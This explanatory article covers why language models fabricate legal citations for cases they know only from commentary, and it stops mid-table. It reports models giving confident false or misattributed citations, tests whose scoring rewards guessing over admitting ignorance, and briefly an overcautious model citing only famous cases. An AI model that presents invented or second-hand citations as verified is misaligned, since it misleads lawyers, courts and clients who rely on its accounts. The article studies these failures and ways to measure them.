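# Teaching language models to withhold a legal citation they know only from commentary

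## Primary sources, commentary and the exact citation

A legal citation is a short string that tells a reader where to find a judgment, statute or other legal text. Large language models are now common tools in legal work, but when asked for a citation, they often produce a correctly formatted string that matches no case or belongs to a different one. The best-known errors involve cases that never existed, but models also give wrong citations for real cases. Lawyers write a great deal about judgments, so a model trained on this commentary can say a lot about a judgment even if its training data included neither the judgment's text nor its citation.

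A *primary source* is the text of a judgment, statute, regulation or treaty. *Secondary commentary* is writing about the law, such as a treatise, journal article, law-firm note or news report. An *identifier* is the exact string that locates a primary source. *Fabrication* means giving an identifier that does not exist or that belongs to another source.

*Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* is a 1993 judgment of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on whether a trial judge could fairly try dozens of asbestos claims together. Few people outside mass-injury litigation will have heard of it. Suppose that a treatise on civil procedure discusses the judgment by name for a paragraph, that a model is trained on the treatise, and that a user asks the model for the reporter citation. The right answer is 995 F.2d 346. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) checked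 citations generated by ChatGPT models and found 995 F.2d 348 attached to a case called "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas", with the Second Circuit as the court, 1993 as the year and a believable page range. Page 348 of that volume falls inside the *Malcolm* opinion, so the name and the starting page were both wrong.

### What an identifier does

The citation 995 F.2d 346 means volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series, starting at page 346. The number identifies the text more reliably than the parties' names, because the same parties can appear in many cases and people abbreviate their names differently. But a citation with one wrong digit still looks valid. In a Pennsylvania case that Liu and colleagues describe, an attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* under 2019 WL 1396975, a number from the commercial database Westlaw. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a case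 from a federal court in New York.

Other legal systems build their identifiers differently. UK courts assign a *neutral citation*, which doesn't depend on any publisher. The Supreme Court's 2019 judgment on the suspension of Parliament is [2019] UKSC 41, where 41 means it was the court's forty-first judgment that year. The *European Case Law Identifier*, or ECLI, has five parts separated by colons. In ECLI:EU:C:2014:317, the identifier for the *Google Spain* ruling on search engines and privacy, the parts after "ECLI" stand for the European Union, the Court of Justice, the year and a serial number. The identifier for legislation is usually an article or section number and the name of the instrument, as in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

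A *pinpoint* adds the page or paragraph where the passage relied on appears. When the Fifth Circuit (2026) cited *Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610, 615, 610 was the page where the case begins and 615 was the pinpoint. A judgment can also have more than one correct identifier, and anyone marking a model's answers has to allow for that. *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, is both 114 Cal.App.5th 426 and 336 Cal. Rptr. 3d 897, because two series of reports print it.

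A lawyer who uses the identifier to find the text then has to read it. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation suit in Brooklyn, defence counsel used an AI tool to find cases and filed a brief citing one that does not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) reports the judge's ruling that Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules obliges attorneys to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. The judge found a violation but imposed no sanction.

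The rule has practical reasons. A judgment's force comes from what the court decided on particular facts, and a summary drops most of those facts. The treatise may also describe a passing remark, or a point a later court has overturned. A lawyer who wants to stop a joint trial of thirty asbestos claims needs to know which differences between the plaintiffs troubled the Second Circuit in *Malcolm*, and a paragraph of commentary may not list them.

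### Four states of knowledge

What the model can honestly offer the *Malcolm* user depends on what its training text contained. There are four possibilities.

| What training text contained | In the *Malcolm* example | Can the model recall the number? | First-hand basis for what the judgment says? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The primary text | The Second Circuit's opinion | Usually, if the copy carried its citation | Yes |
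| The identifier, but only in commentary | A treatise footnote with 995 F.2d 346 | Yes | No |
| Commentary without the identifier | A paragraph that names and summarises the case | No, only guess | No |
| Nothing | No mention anywhere | No, only guess | No |

The two middle rows together make up *commentary-only support*: everything the model has about the source comes from people writing about it.

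The table simplifies real cases. When a US court releases an opinion, it carries a docket number (the court's own file number) but no reporter citation, because the reporter volume is published later. So a model could have trained on the full text of *Malcolm* and still not know its citation, 995 F.2d 346. Even if a citation was in the training data, the model may not be able to recall it, for example if it appeared only once in a footnote.

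Commentary is easily separated from its citations. The free electronic text of Holmes's *The Common Law*, a classic treatise, collects the footnotes at the end, so someone who reads only one chapter gets the argument without the references. The same can happen to a model when its developer splits long documents into pieces for training.

A later judgment that cites *Malcolm* is a primary source in its own right, but like the treatise, it is second-hand evidence of what is in *Malcolm*. It therefore belongs with the commentary in the last column of the table.

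The four states can look identical to a user, who sees only a confident citation with a volume, a reporter and a page. Developers of closed models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot look up which state applies. A model's tendency to invent a missing number instead of leaving it out has to do with how training and testing reward guesses.

### The right number is not a reading of the case

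Whether a citation is correct is a separate question from whether the model has any first-hand basis for what it tells the user about the source. Looking up 995 F.2d 346 answers only the first. If the model learned the number from a treatise footnote, it can give a perfect citation and then describe the holding (what the court decided) entirely from the treatise author's commentary. It has fabricated nothing by the definition above, but the user will reasonably take the exact number as a sign that the model has the court's judgment itself to draw on.

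Liu and colleagues' taxonomy of citation errors, drawn from real court filings, makes a similar division. Two of its five categories concern the identifier: citations that match no case, and citations whose name and number belong to different cases. The other three are wrong pinpoints, inaccurate quotations and misstatements of what the case holds, which can be checked only against the text of the case. Standard tools are much better at checking the identifier. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for something it does not support will still pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's service for checking a case's status. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that lawyers are obliged to verify "the citations and propositions they submit to courts".

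An experiment in Demir (2026), *Commit or Abstain?*, shows how hard it is to tell from a model's answers whether its knowledge is first-hand or second-hand. It used CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks which of five holdings a court attributed to a cited case. When shown only the cited case's citation, without the surrounding passage, the strongest models chose correctly about three times in four, compared with one time in five for guessing. Demir concludes that these models have learned much of the case law itself. That may be right, but the correct options in CaseHOLD are summaries that later courts wrote in brackets after the citation, so a model could have learned the pairing from those later opinions without ever training on the cited judgment. The task also supplies the citation and asks for the holding, which is the reverse of the *Malcolm* request.

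A good treatise author probably explains *Malcolm* better than a model's own summary of the opinion would, and lawyers learn most of their law second-hand. A model that knows the case only from commentary can therefore still discuss it, but it should not present that material as if it came from the opinion itself, even if the treatise is right.

*Dec v. Mullin*, a Seventh Circuit appeal, is a human parallel. A lawyer cited two non-existent cases and, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), later admitted copying them from another brief that nobody could locate. The court admonished him for vouching for sources he had never looked at, even though the legal standard he cited them for was undisputed.

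### Terms for a model's answers

The figures in the next few paragraphs are made up so that the arithmetic comes out cleanly.

*Closed-book* answering means answering from training alone, with no search tool or supplied documents. Suppose a model receives 100 requests like the *Malcolm* one and gives 60 correct citations closed-book and 95 with a search tool. Only the closed-book score measures what the model learned in training.

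*Abstention* means declining to give the requested identifier. A model that abstains can still pass on what the treatise said about the case. Suppose that in the closed-book run the model gives an identifier 80 times and abstains 20 times. Of the 80 identifiers, 60 are right and 20 are fabrications. The tester then makes the model answer the 20 questions it declined, and it gets 5 right. Those 5 are *false abstentions*, cases where the model withheld an identifier it could have given correctly.

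To *hedge* is to give an identifier together with a statement of doubt about it. Suppose 30 of the 80 answers come with a warning, and 12 of those 30 are right (40%), compared with 48 of the 50 without one (96%). The warnings are informative, but the user still gets 18 wrong identifiers that they could paste into a brief.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated or implied confidence and the share of answers that are right. If the model gets 60 of 80 answers right (75%) but gives 90% confidence for each, it is overconfident by 15 points. If it gives 75% for each, it is perfectly calibrated, but the scores don't help anyone decide which citation to check because they are all the same.

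*Discrimination* covers that gap: it is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the absolute level of the scores. The usual measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(right scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

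An answer with no warning counts as a high score, and an answer with a warning as a low one. Among the 60 right answers, 48 score high and 12 low; among the 20 wrong ones, 2 score high and 18 low. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the chance that they tie is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. AUROC counts ties as half, so it is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect ranking. The model that claims 75% on everything has an AUROC of 0.5.

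Real models can also have similar calibration but differ in how well they detect that no right answer is available. Demir trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a version of CaseHOLD that sometimes lacked the right holding and offered "none of these" as an option. One copy learned from another model's probabilities and the other from the correct answers. Their calibration errors were nearly equal, at 0.025 and 0.023 (zero is perfect). But the first copy was worse at telling items without a right holding from items with one, with an AUROC of 0.777 compared with 0.889 for the second. The test involved choosing holdings, and a model's confidence in a recalled citation could behave differently.

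### From *Mata v. Avianca* to two thousand cases

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan, made fabricated citations famous. The plaintiff's lawyers had limited access to federal case law and used ChatGPT to research a reply to a motion to dismiss. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the submission included at least six decisions that did not exist, among them *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court asked questions, the lawyers handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered letters to the client and to every judge falsely named on an opinion. He wrote that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). *Mata* belongs in the bottom row of the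 table, since there was nothing to know about *Varghese*. The *Malcolm* user's position is different because that case is real and the model can offer something true about it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known record of such matters. His database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on AI-fabricated material, plus a few where nobody confirmed the use of AI. On 19 October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters, by Demir's count, and in 933 of them (42%) someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The categories overlap, and *Mata* itself appears under both invented and misrepresented case law. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November. Coverage is strongest for the United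 States, where court records are easiest to get. A separate UK tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

These counts include only what courts noticed, so they don't give an error rate. They also omit correct citations to cases that nobody read. For example, a brief that cites *Malcolm* correctly as 995 F.2d 346, for a point the treatise happened to get right, never enters the database even if nobody opened the case.

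The trend is less clear than the total. Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 are 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter when Robert wrote, and he credits most of the fall to better models and tools. But the fourth quarter was little more than half over, and late additions may still raise the recent figures. Liu and colleagues gave the same drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models up to late 2025 and found no consistent decline in fabricated citations. Outside law, however, UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports an analysis, not peer reviewed, in which the newest models almost never attributed information to non-existent academic sources.

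## Why a model invents an identifier for a case it has read about

A model that has read about *Malcolm* only in the treatise paragraph can give the holding, the court and perhaps the year, but it can't work out the citation from them. Volume 995, page 346 is where the publisher printed the opinion. The citation could have been the same if the Second Circuit had decided the appeal the other way.

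Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts like a case's citation arbitrary, because knowing other facts of the same kind doesn't help anyone work them out. A model can't derive the page a case is reported on from its holding, because no rule connects the two. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right without ever having seen it because it can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

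Citations are partly predictable. Reporter volumes come out in date order, so a model that has the year can narrow down the volume. If that leaves 20 volumes of 1,500 pages each, a random guess at the volume and page is right one time in 30,000. UK neutral citations are easier to guess. If a court hands down 60 judgments in a year, and the model has the court and the year, a random serial number is right one time in 60. But each of the 59 wrong numbers belongs to a real judgment of the same court from the same year, so the mistake is harder to spot.

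### Judging a citation and writing one

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus, and the result is a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads a model to make false statements even if every document in the corpus is true.

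Their argument compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them taken from the (true) training text and half chosen at random from all the plausible errors. The task is to sort the pile into valid and invalid. Any base model can do this sorting after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every statement: call a statement valid if its probability is above a cut-off, and invalid otherwise. The cut-off is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. A model that wrote only true statements and matched the training text well would also sort the pile well. So if nothing in the training text makes good sorting possible, the model's own writing must contain errors:

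err ≥ 2 × misjudged − valid/errors − δ

Here *err* is the share of the model's output that is wrong, *misjudged* is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly, and *valid/errors* is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often statements above the cut-off appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its training loss just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

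When the pile contains case citations, a model that has never seen the number for *Malcolm* can't tell 995 F.2d 346 from 991 F.2d 512. It gives both a tiny probability and calls both invalid, which is wrong half the time. If half of the cases are like this and the model sorts the other half perfectly, it misjudges 25% of the pile, and at least about 50% of the citations it writes are wrong.

### The seen-once bound, with numbers

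Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often new citations will be to cases missing from the training text. Suppose the text contains 10 million case citations, and 1 million of them are to cases cited only once. About one in ten further citations will then be to a case the text never cites. A base model that imitates this text will also cite unfamiliar cases about a tenth of the time, but it has to make up the citation numbers. The cases cited once are used only to estimate this rate. A model could memorise all of them and still fabricate just as often, because the errors concern cases it never saw cited.

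Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of times the training text gives a citation for a case. s is the number of cases cited exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of plausible wrong citations for any case.

Suppose the 10 million citations refer to 2 million different cases, 1 million of which appear only once. Then s is 10% rather than 50%, because N counts citations, not cases. With 30,000 plausible wrong citations for each case, the second term is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and the third is about 4.2 points. The fabrication rate is therefore at least 5.8% minus δ. For the court with 60 judgments a year, the second term grows to 3.4 points, and the bound falls to about 2.4% minus δ.

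This average weights questions by how often they come up in the training text, so famous cases pull it down. It is a poor guide to the case of the *Malcolm* user, whose model never saw the number and will almost certainly be wrong if it answers. The argument does explain why a base model answers at all. Legal writing is full of citations, and writers rarely stop in the middle of one to admit that they don't know the number, so a model that imitates legal writing will supply a number too.

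### Does the bound fit legal text?

The proof needs strong assumptions. The 2025 version assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random, independently of the others, and can be written only one way. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the same mix of questions as the text answers. Real legal text breaks all of these assumptions. For example, a judgment can have two correct citations, as *Noland* does, and commentators make typing errors. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to raise the fabrication rate.

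The 2023 version also assumes that each document contains at most one fact. A judicial opinion may cite fifty cases, and Kalai and Vempala concede that several facts per document could make fabrication rarer than their bound implies.

Kalai and Vempala's bound has another weakness, which *Innovation* (2026) points out. If one assumes only that every unseen citation is equally likely to be correct, the correction term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound is uninformative. This is already the case with 10 million documents and 30,000 wrong citations for every right one. Kalai and Vempala can avoid this by also assuming that every unseen citation is equally likely to appear in further text. That is false for case law, because lawyers cite a Supreme Court judgment far more often than a trial court's ruling. The 2025 version is more realistic because it allows some cases to come up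 much more often than others.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how fabrication depends on the seen-once rate and on miscalibration. Because the coefficients varied so much with model type, model size and data, Miao and Kearns limited their claims to the general direction of the relationship. The 5.8% above therefore illustrates the formula and is not a forecast for any real model.

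Kalai and Vempala doubted that the bound explains invented references. Researchers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites appears on a CV, a university page and several indexes. They suspected that a model that still gets such a reference wrong may lack the capacity to store so many facts. Among judgments, a landmark case appears thousands of times, but nobody lists a routine district court ruling on a CV, and a single later opinion may be the only text that cites it. The seen-once rate is therefore probably higher for case law than for journal articles, though outsiders can't check this for closed models.

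### The format is easy, the number is not

In the example above, the model sees the format of a citation 10 million times: a volume, a reporter, a page, a court and a year. It may see the number of any particular case only once, or never. So it learns to format citations correctly long before it learns the right numbers, and a well-formed citation isn't evidence that it knows the number.

Older models did not have this problem. Kalai and Vempala point to trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two and produced mostly gibberish, so nobody mistook their output for fact. The false citation that Liu and colleagues found inside the pages of *Malcolm* came from a model that imitates text much better.

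Kalai and colleagues show the same thing by asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month. They told it to answer only if it knew, but it answered in all three attempts, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each answer was in the right format but wrong, since he was born in the autumn.

In the largest relevant count, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 academic references from ten models and searched for each in three scholarly databases. The share without a confirmed match ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are somewhat too high, since 8 of the 75 supposedly invented references that were checked were real.

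A reader would struggle to spot the invented references by eye, but a simple classifier that Naser trained on features of the reference text alone did fairly well. It reached an AUROC of 0.834 on references from models it had not trained on, which means that when given one real and one invented reference, it rated the invented one as more likely to be genuine about one time in six. Such a classifier would probably do worse on case citations, because they contain less information than an article's authors, title and journal.

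Every model also did worse when Naser asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones, as one would expect if older works appear more often in training text. The direction of this difference is more trustworthy than its size, because the overall rates Naser gives for the two prompts, 74.1% and 55.0%, are inconsistent with a table in which the worst model's rate is 56.8%.

When Naser gave the models the same topics without asking for references, the software detected no formal citations in any of the 3,030 replies. These models invented references when asked for them, so it is important to know when a model will decline to give one.

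### Recognising a name can switch off a refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside small open models for what triggers a refusal. They worked mainly on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of separate signals, or *features*, many of which correspond to something a person can name.

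Researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between. Across all four subjects, some of the models' internal features activated almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature.

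To find out whether these features do anything, the researchers changed them and put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smaller Gemma model:

| Change to the model | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the unknown-name feature | Almost 100% refusal |
| Remove the unknown-name feature | Far fewer refusals |
| Strengthen the known-name feature | Slightly fewer refusals |

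The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent an answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse a question about a famous player. This also weakened the parts of the model that look up facts about a name, so the feature affects recall as well as refusal.

This is good evidence that the features help cause refusals, but the changes were drastic, with an added signal about twice as strong as the model's entire normal activity at that point. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama.

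Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, seems to have a similar mechanism, with refusal as the default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user asks a question, and features for familiar names turn it off. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. When researchers strengthened the familiar-name features, the model named a sport apparently at random.

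When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the same model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar-name features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and the model refused once researchers suppressed them enough. It had declined the same request about a less famous researcher without any intervention.

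These are close studies of a few prompts. Contrary to expectation, strengthening the unknown-name features alone did not make the model refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport, so the mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

### Why a familiar case may be the worst one

The Karpathy request resembles the *Malcolm* request because in both the name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found respond to a name regardless of what is asked about it. Their rule counts a name as known if the model gives two correct facts about it, so *Malcolm* would count as known if the model could give the court and the year, even if it had never seen the citation.

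Commentary could therefore make fabrication more likely. A treatise paragraph that discusses *Malcolm* without its citation makes the name more familiar but doesn't teach the model the number. If nobody had written about the case, the model would still refuse to give a citation. If this is right, models fabricate identifiers most often for cases they know from commentary that omits them. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used the names of judgments.

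Case names might add to the problem because they contain names a model may know from elsewhere. A model may recognise National Gypsum, a large company, from business news without having read about the appeal. The invented *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* includes the name of a real airline. A feature that responds to the airline could switch off the refusal for a case that doesn't exist, though none of these studies tested this.

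Some evidence points the other way. Naser describes a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, and 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. More writing about a subject usually means its references are repeated more often, and the same should be true of the citation for a much-discussed case. The inference above concerns only cases that are often discussed but whose citations are rarely given. Testing it would require keeping the amount of commentary the same and varying whether it includes the citation.

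Models also have some information about whether an answer is right, beyond whether a name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. That is well above chance, but the model had still given the wrong answers.

### Tests that reward a guess

The seen-once bound does not mean that an assistant must invent a number. Kalai and colleagues say that fabrication is inevitable only for base models. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never fabricates.

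Such a program escapes the bound because it admits ignorance far more often than the training text does, which makes its δ large. This quantity measures how well a model imitates text, so a model with a large δ can still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. For example, a model that declines to give the *Malcolm* citation and puts almost no confidence in any guess is well calibrated about that citation.

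Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains after post-training to the way models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a guess with a one in 30,000 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If the hypothetical model from the previous section had also answered the 20 requests it declined, its score would have risen from 60 to 65 and its fabrications from 20 to 35, and a leaderboard would have ranked it higher.

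"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing. The paper proposes deducting points for wrong answers.

They did not test this argument about incentives by training models under different scoring rules. Developers also work against the incentive. In its Gemma 2 report, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, Google says that training examples that encourage refusals improved the model's factual accuracy. If the newest models in the analysis that UA.News reported were working closed-book, their near-perfect record on academic references suggests that developers can overcome the incentive.

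Models still clearly lean towards answering legal questions. On the 1,670 CaseHOLD questions that Demir left without a correct holding, six text-generating models chose a wrong holding 38% to 86% of the time instead of "none of these". When the correct holding was included, each model chose "none of these" less than 8% of the time. This is consistent with training that rewarded guessing, but Demir measured only the models' answers, and the task was choosing a holding rather than recalling a citation.

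## Measuring fabricated citations and abstention

Published figures on fabricated legal citations are hard to compare because the tests use different models, questions, definitions of a wrong answer and databases for checking citations. In one 2026 test, 20 of 21 models named a specific authority in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers. In another, the best models invented 0.2% of the statute sections they cited.

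### Reconstructing a court's list of authorities

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, turned 1,000 recent US judicial opinions into 23,646 test items and put them to 21 models closed-book. There are five tasks:

| Task | Items | What the model receives | What it must produce | Scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 4,899 | A lawyer's question based on an opinion | The cases the opinion cites | 0.06–6.80 |
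| Completion | 4,899 | The same kind of question plus two to four of the citations | The remaining citations | 0.83–6.35 |
| Error detection | 5,474 | A paragraph with one citation, sometimes altered | A verdict and any correction | 41.08–75.59 |
| Case matching | 1,997 | The facts of a case, without names | The case | 34.62–74.00 |
| Verification | 6,377 | A legal point and a case cited for it | A verdict and, if needed, the right case | 67.04–96.07 |

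Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on both retrieval and completion. Size and legal training helped only a little. On retrieval, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 3.82, compared with 1.47 for the 8-billion version, and SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text, scored 3.77.

The score on these two tasks is called F1:

F1 = 2 × matches / (citations given + citations on the court's list)

One retrieval question is about a passenger in New Jersey who wants to challenge a warrantless search of the car. The opinion behind the question cites at least 13 cases. If it cited exactly 13 and a model offered five cases, only one of them among the 13, the model would score 2 / (5 + 13), or about 11%. The score would be the same whether the other four were fabricated or were real cases useful to a lawyer.

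The lists are also a poor guide to what a good answer contains. A New Hampshire question asks for cases on whether possession alone proves an intent to distribute drugs. The expected answers include *Rodriguez v. United States*, 135 S. Ct. 1609, a Supreme Court judgment on how long the police may prolong a traffic stop. It has nothing to do with the question and is listed only because the court cited it somewhere in its opinion. A model that names *Rodriguez* could still lose the point by giving its other correct citation, 575 U.S. 348, because the matching rule compares strings of text. So a score below 7 shows that models can't reproduce a court's list from memory, but not how many of their citations are false.

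Models scored much higher on the other three tasks, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at checking a citation than at producing one. They may be right, but the marking exaggerates the difference. GPT-4o-mini marked answers on these three tasks from 0 to 5, and naming the wrong case in the matching task earned 2 points, or 40 out of 100. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44 on that task, about what they would have scored by naming a wrong case every time.

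In the published example of a verification item, the question contains the answer. It names and describes a Utah judgment, then asks whether the user can cite a Kansas judgment for the same principle, and the correct answer is the Utah judgment. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 96.07 on verification and 2.85 on retrieval.

### Which failures count as misleading

Chen and colleagues also wanted to know what models do when they fail, since an admission of ignorance is much less harmful than a false citation. Their Misleading Answer Rate (MAR) covers retrieval, completion and case matching:

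MAR = low-scoring answers that name an authority / all low-scoring answers

A low-scoring answer is one with 40 points or fewer. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, at 89.24%, and every other model was above 94%.

Because the rate leaves out answers that scored well, it doesn't measure how often a model misleads its users. Suppose one model fails 1,000 questions and names an authority in 950 of them, while another fails 100 and names one in 95. Both have a MAR of 95%, though the first misled its users ten times as often. The omission makes little difference for retrieval and completion, where nearly every answer scores low, but it would matter in a comparison of better models.

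A bigger problem is that some "misleading" answers contain no false citation. If a model answers the New Jersey question with three citations, all on the court's list of 13, its F1 is 6 / 16, or 37.5%. That is below the cut-off, so a short and entirely correct answer counts as misleading. An answer that gives five real and relevant cases the court did not cite also counts as misleading.

Chen and colleagues knew about the second possibility, and their reviewers sorted a sample of the citations that matched nothing on the lists into fabrications, garbled citations of real cases, real but irrelevant cases, and real and possibly relevant ones. The paper gives no counts for these groups, so readers can't calculate a fabrication rate from the MAR. The prompt also told the models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant authorities directly, so a model could abstain only by ignoring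 its instructions.

### Telling models not to guess

In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues gave three open models permission to abstain. They added an instruction to each retrieval and completion question: "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess." They told the models to say instead that they could not verify the citation and to explain the legal issue briefly, without inventing case names or numbers. Each model answered all 9,798 questions with and without the instruction.

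| Model | MAR without instruction | MAR with instruction | Correct answers, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 0.1%, 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

Given the instruction, Llama abstained on more than a third of the questions, while Mistral almost never abstained. In every case the MAR and the abstention rate add up to 100%, because nearly every answer scored low. The experiment therefore measures how readily each model declined to answer.

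A test that models almost always fail can't show whether they declined the right questions. A model that answers almost nothing correctly loses almost no correct answers by abstaining, even if it picks which questions to decline at random. To find out whether an instruction makes a model withhold citations it knows, a tester needs questions that the model can sometimes answer correctly.

The correct-answer figures are doubtful. In the main test, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, Qwen3-14B had an average F1 of 2.54 out of 100 on retrieval and 6.34 on completion. In the follow-up, with Qwen3-32B as judge, Qwen3-14B had an F1 of 0.1 on the same questions with the original prompts. Any malformed verdict from the follow-up judge counted as a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues advise against comparing the two sets of figures. But judges that were supposed to match strings of text should not produce such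 different scores, so at least one of them was probably unreliable.

The instruction is close to what the *Malcolm* user needs, because it tells the model to withhold the number and still explain the law. But only the citations were marked, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations were accurate or whether the models that abstained said anything useful.

### Letting the model choose its cases

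Liu and colleagues measured fabrication in a more natural setting, starting from real court filings that contained AI fabrications. They inferred the kind of prompt that could have produced these fabrications and gave 92 such prompts to eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025. One prompt was a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay the court's filing fee, and it listed her reasons. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of US opinions.

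GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). A brief with 20 citations would contain a fabrication about one time in four or five at the 1.23% rate, and would average between one and two fabrications at the 6.57% rate.

These rates are much closer to an ordinary user's experience than LegalCiteBench's, and the checking was far better. They probably understate total citation errors, because they count only wrong identifiers. On the other hand, every prompt came from a filing in which some model had already fabricated a citation, so the tasks may be harder than average. All eight models were the free default in ChatGPT at the time, so the results may not apply to the models that paying users had.

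Another complication is that the models' fabrication rates are hard to compare, because each model chose which cases to cite. GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, which other documents had typically cited more than 500 times. For the GPT-4o models, the typical figure was as low as 105. Newer models also put more citations into each document. By the seen-once argument, fabrication should increase as cases become more obscure, yet the GPT-4o models fabricated far less than the GPT-3.5 models while citing less familiar cases, so obscurity can't explain the whole pattern.

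The fabrication rate also doesn't measure abstention. If a model considers ten cases, leaves out one because it can't recall the number, and cites the other nine correctly, its fabrication rate is zero. An overcautious model that cites only *Miranda v. Arizona* and a few other famous cases would also score zero, though its brief would be much less useful.

### Finding the errors afterwards

Another option is to have a model check citations for fabrications. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to test this, using 1,000 excerpts from real appellate briefs and 300 AI-written statements of what a case decided. The briefs date from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. The researchers inserted errors from the five categories in their taxonomy into half of the excerpts.

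The best checker was GPT-5 running as an *agent*, meaning it could take up to 30 steps, such as searching CourtListener or the web, or looking through an opinion. The last column gives its recall, the share of planted errors it found.

| Type of error | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Citation matches no case | 133 S. Ct. 1017 becomes 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 100% |
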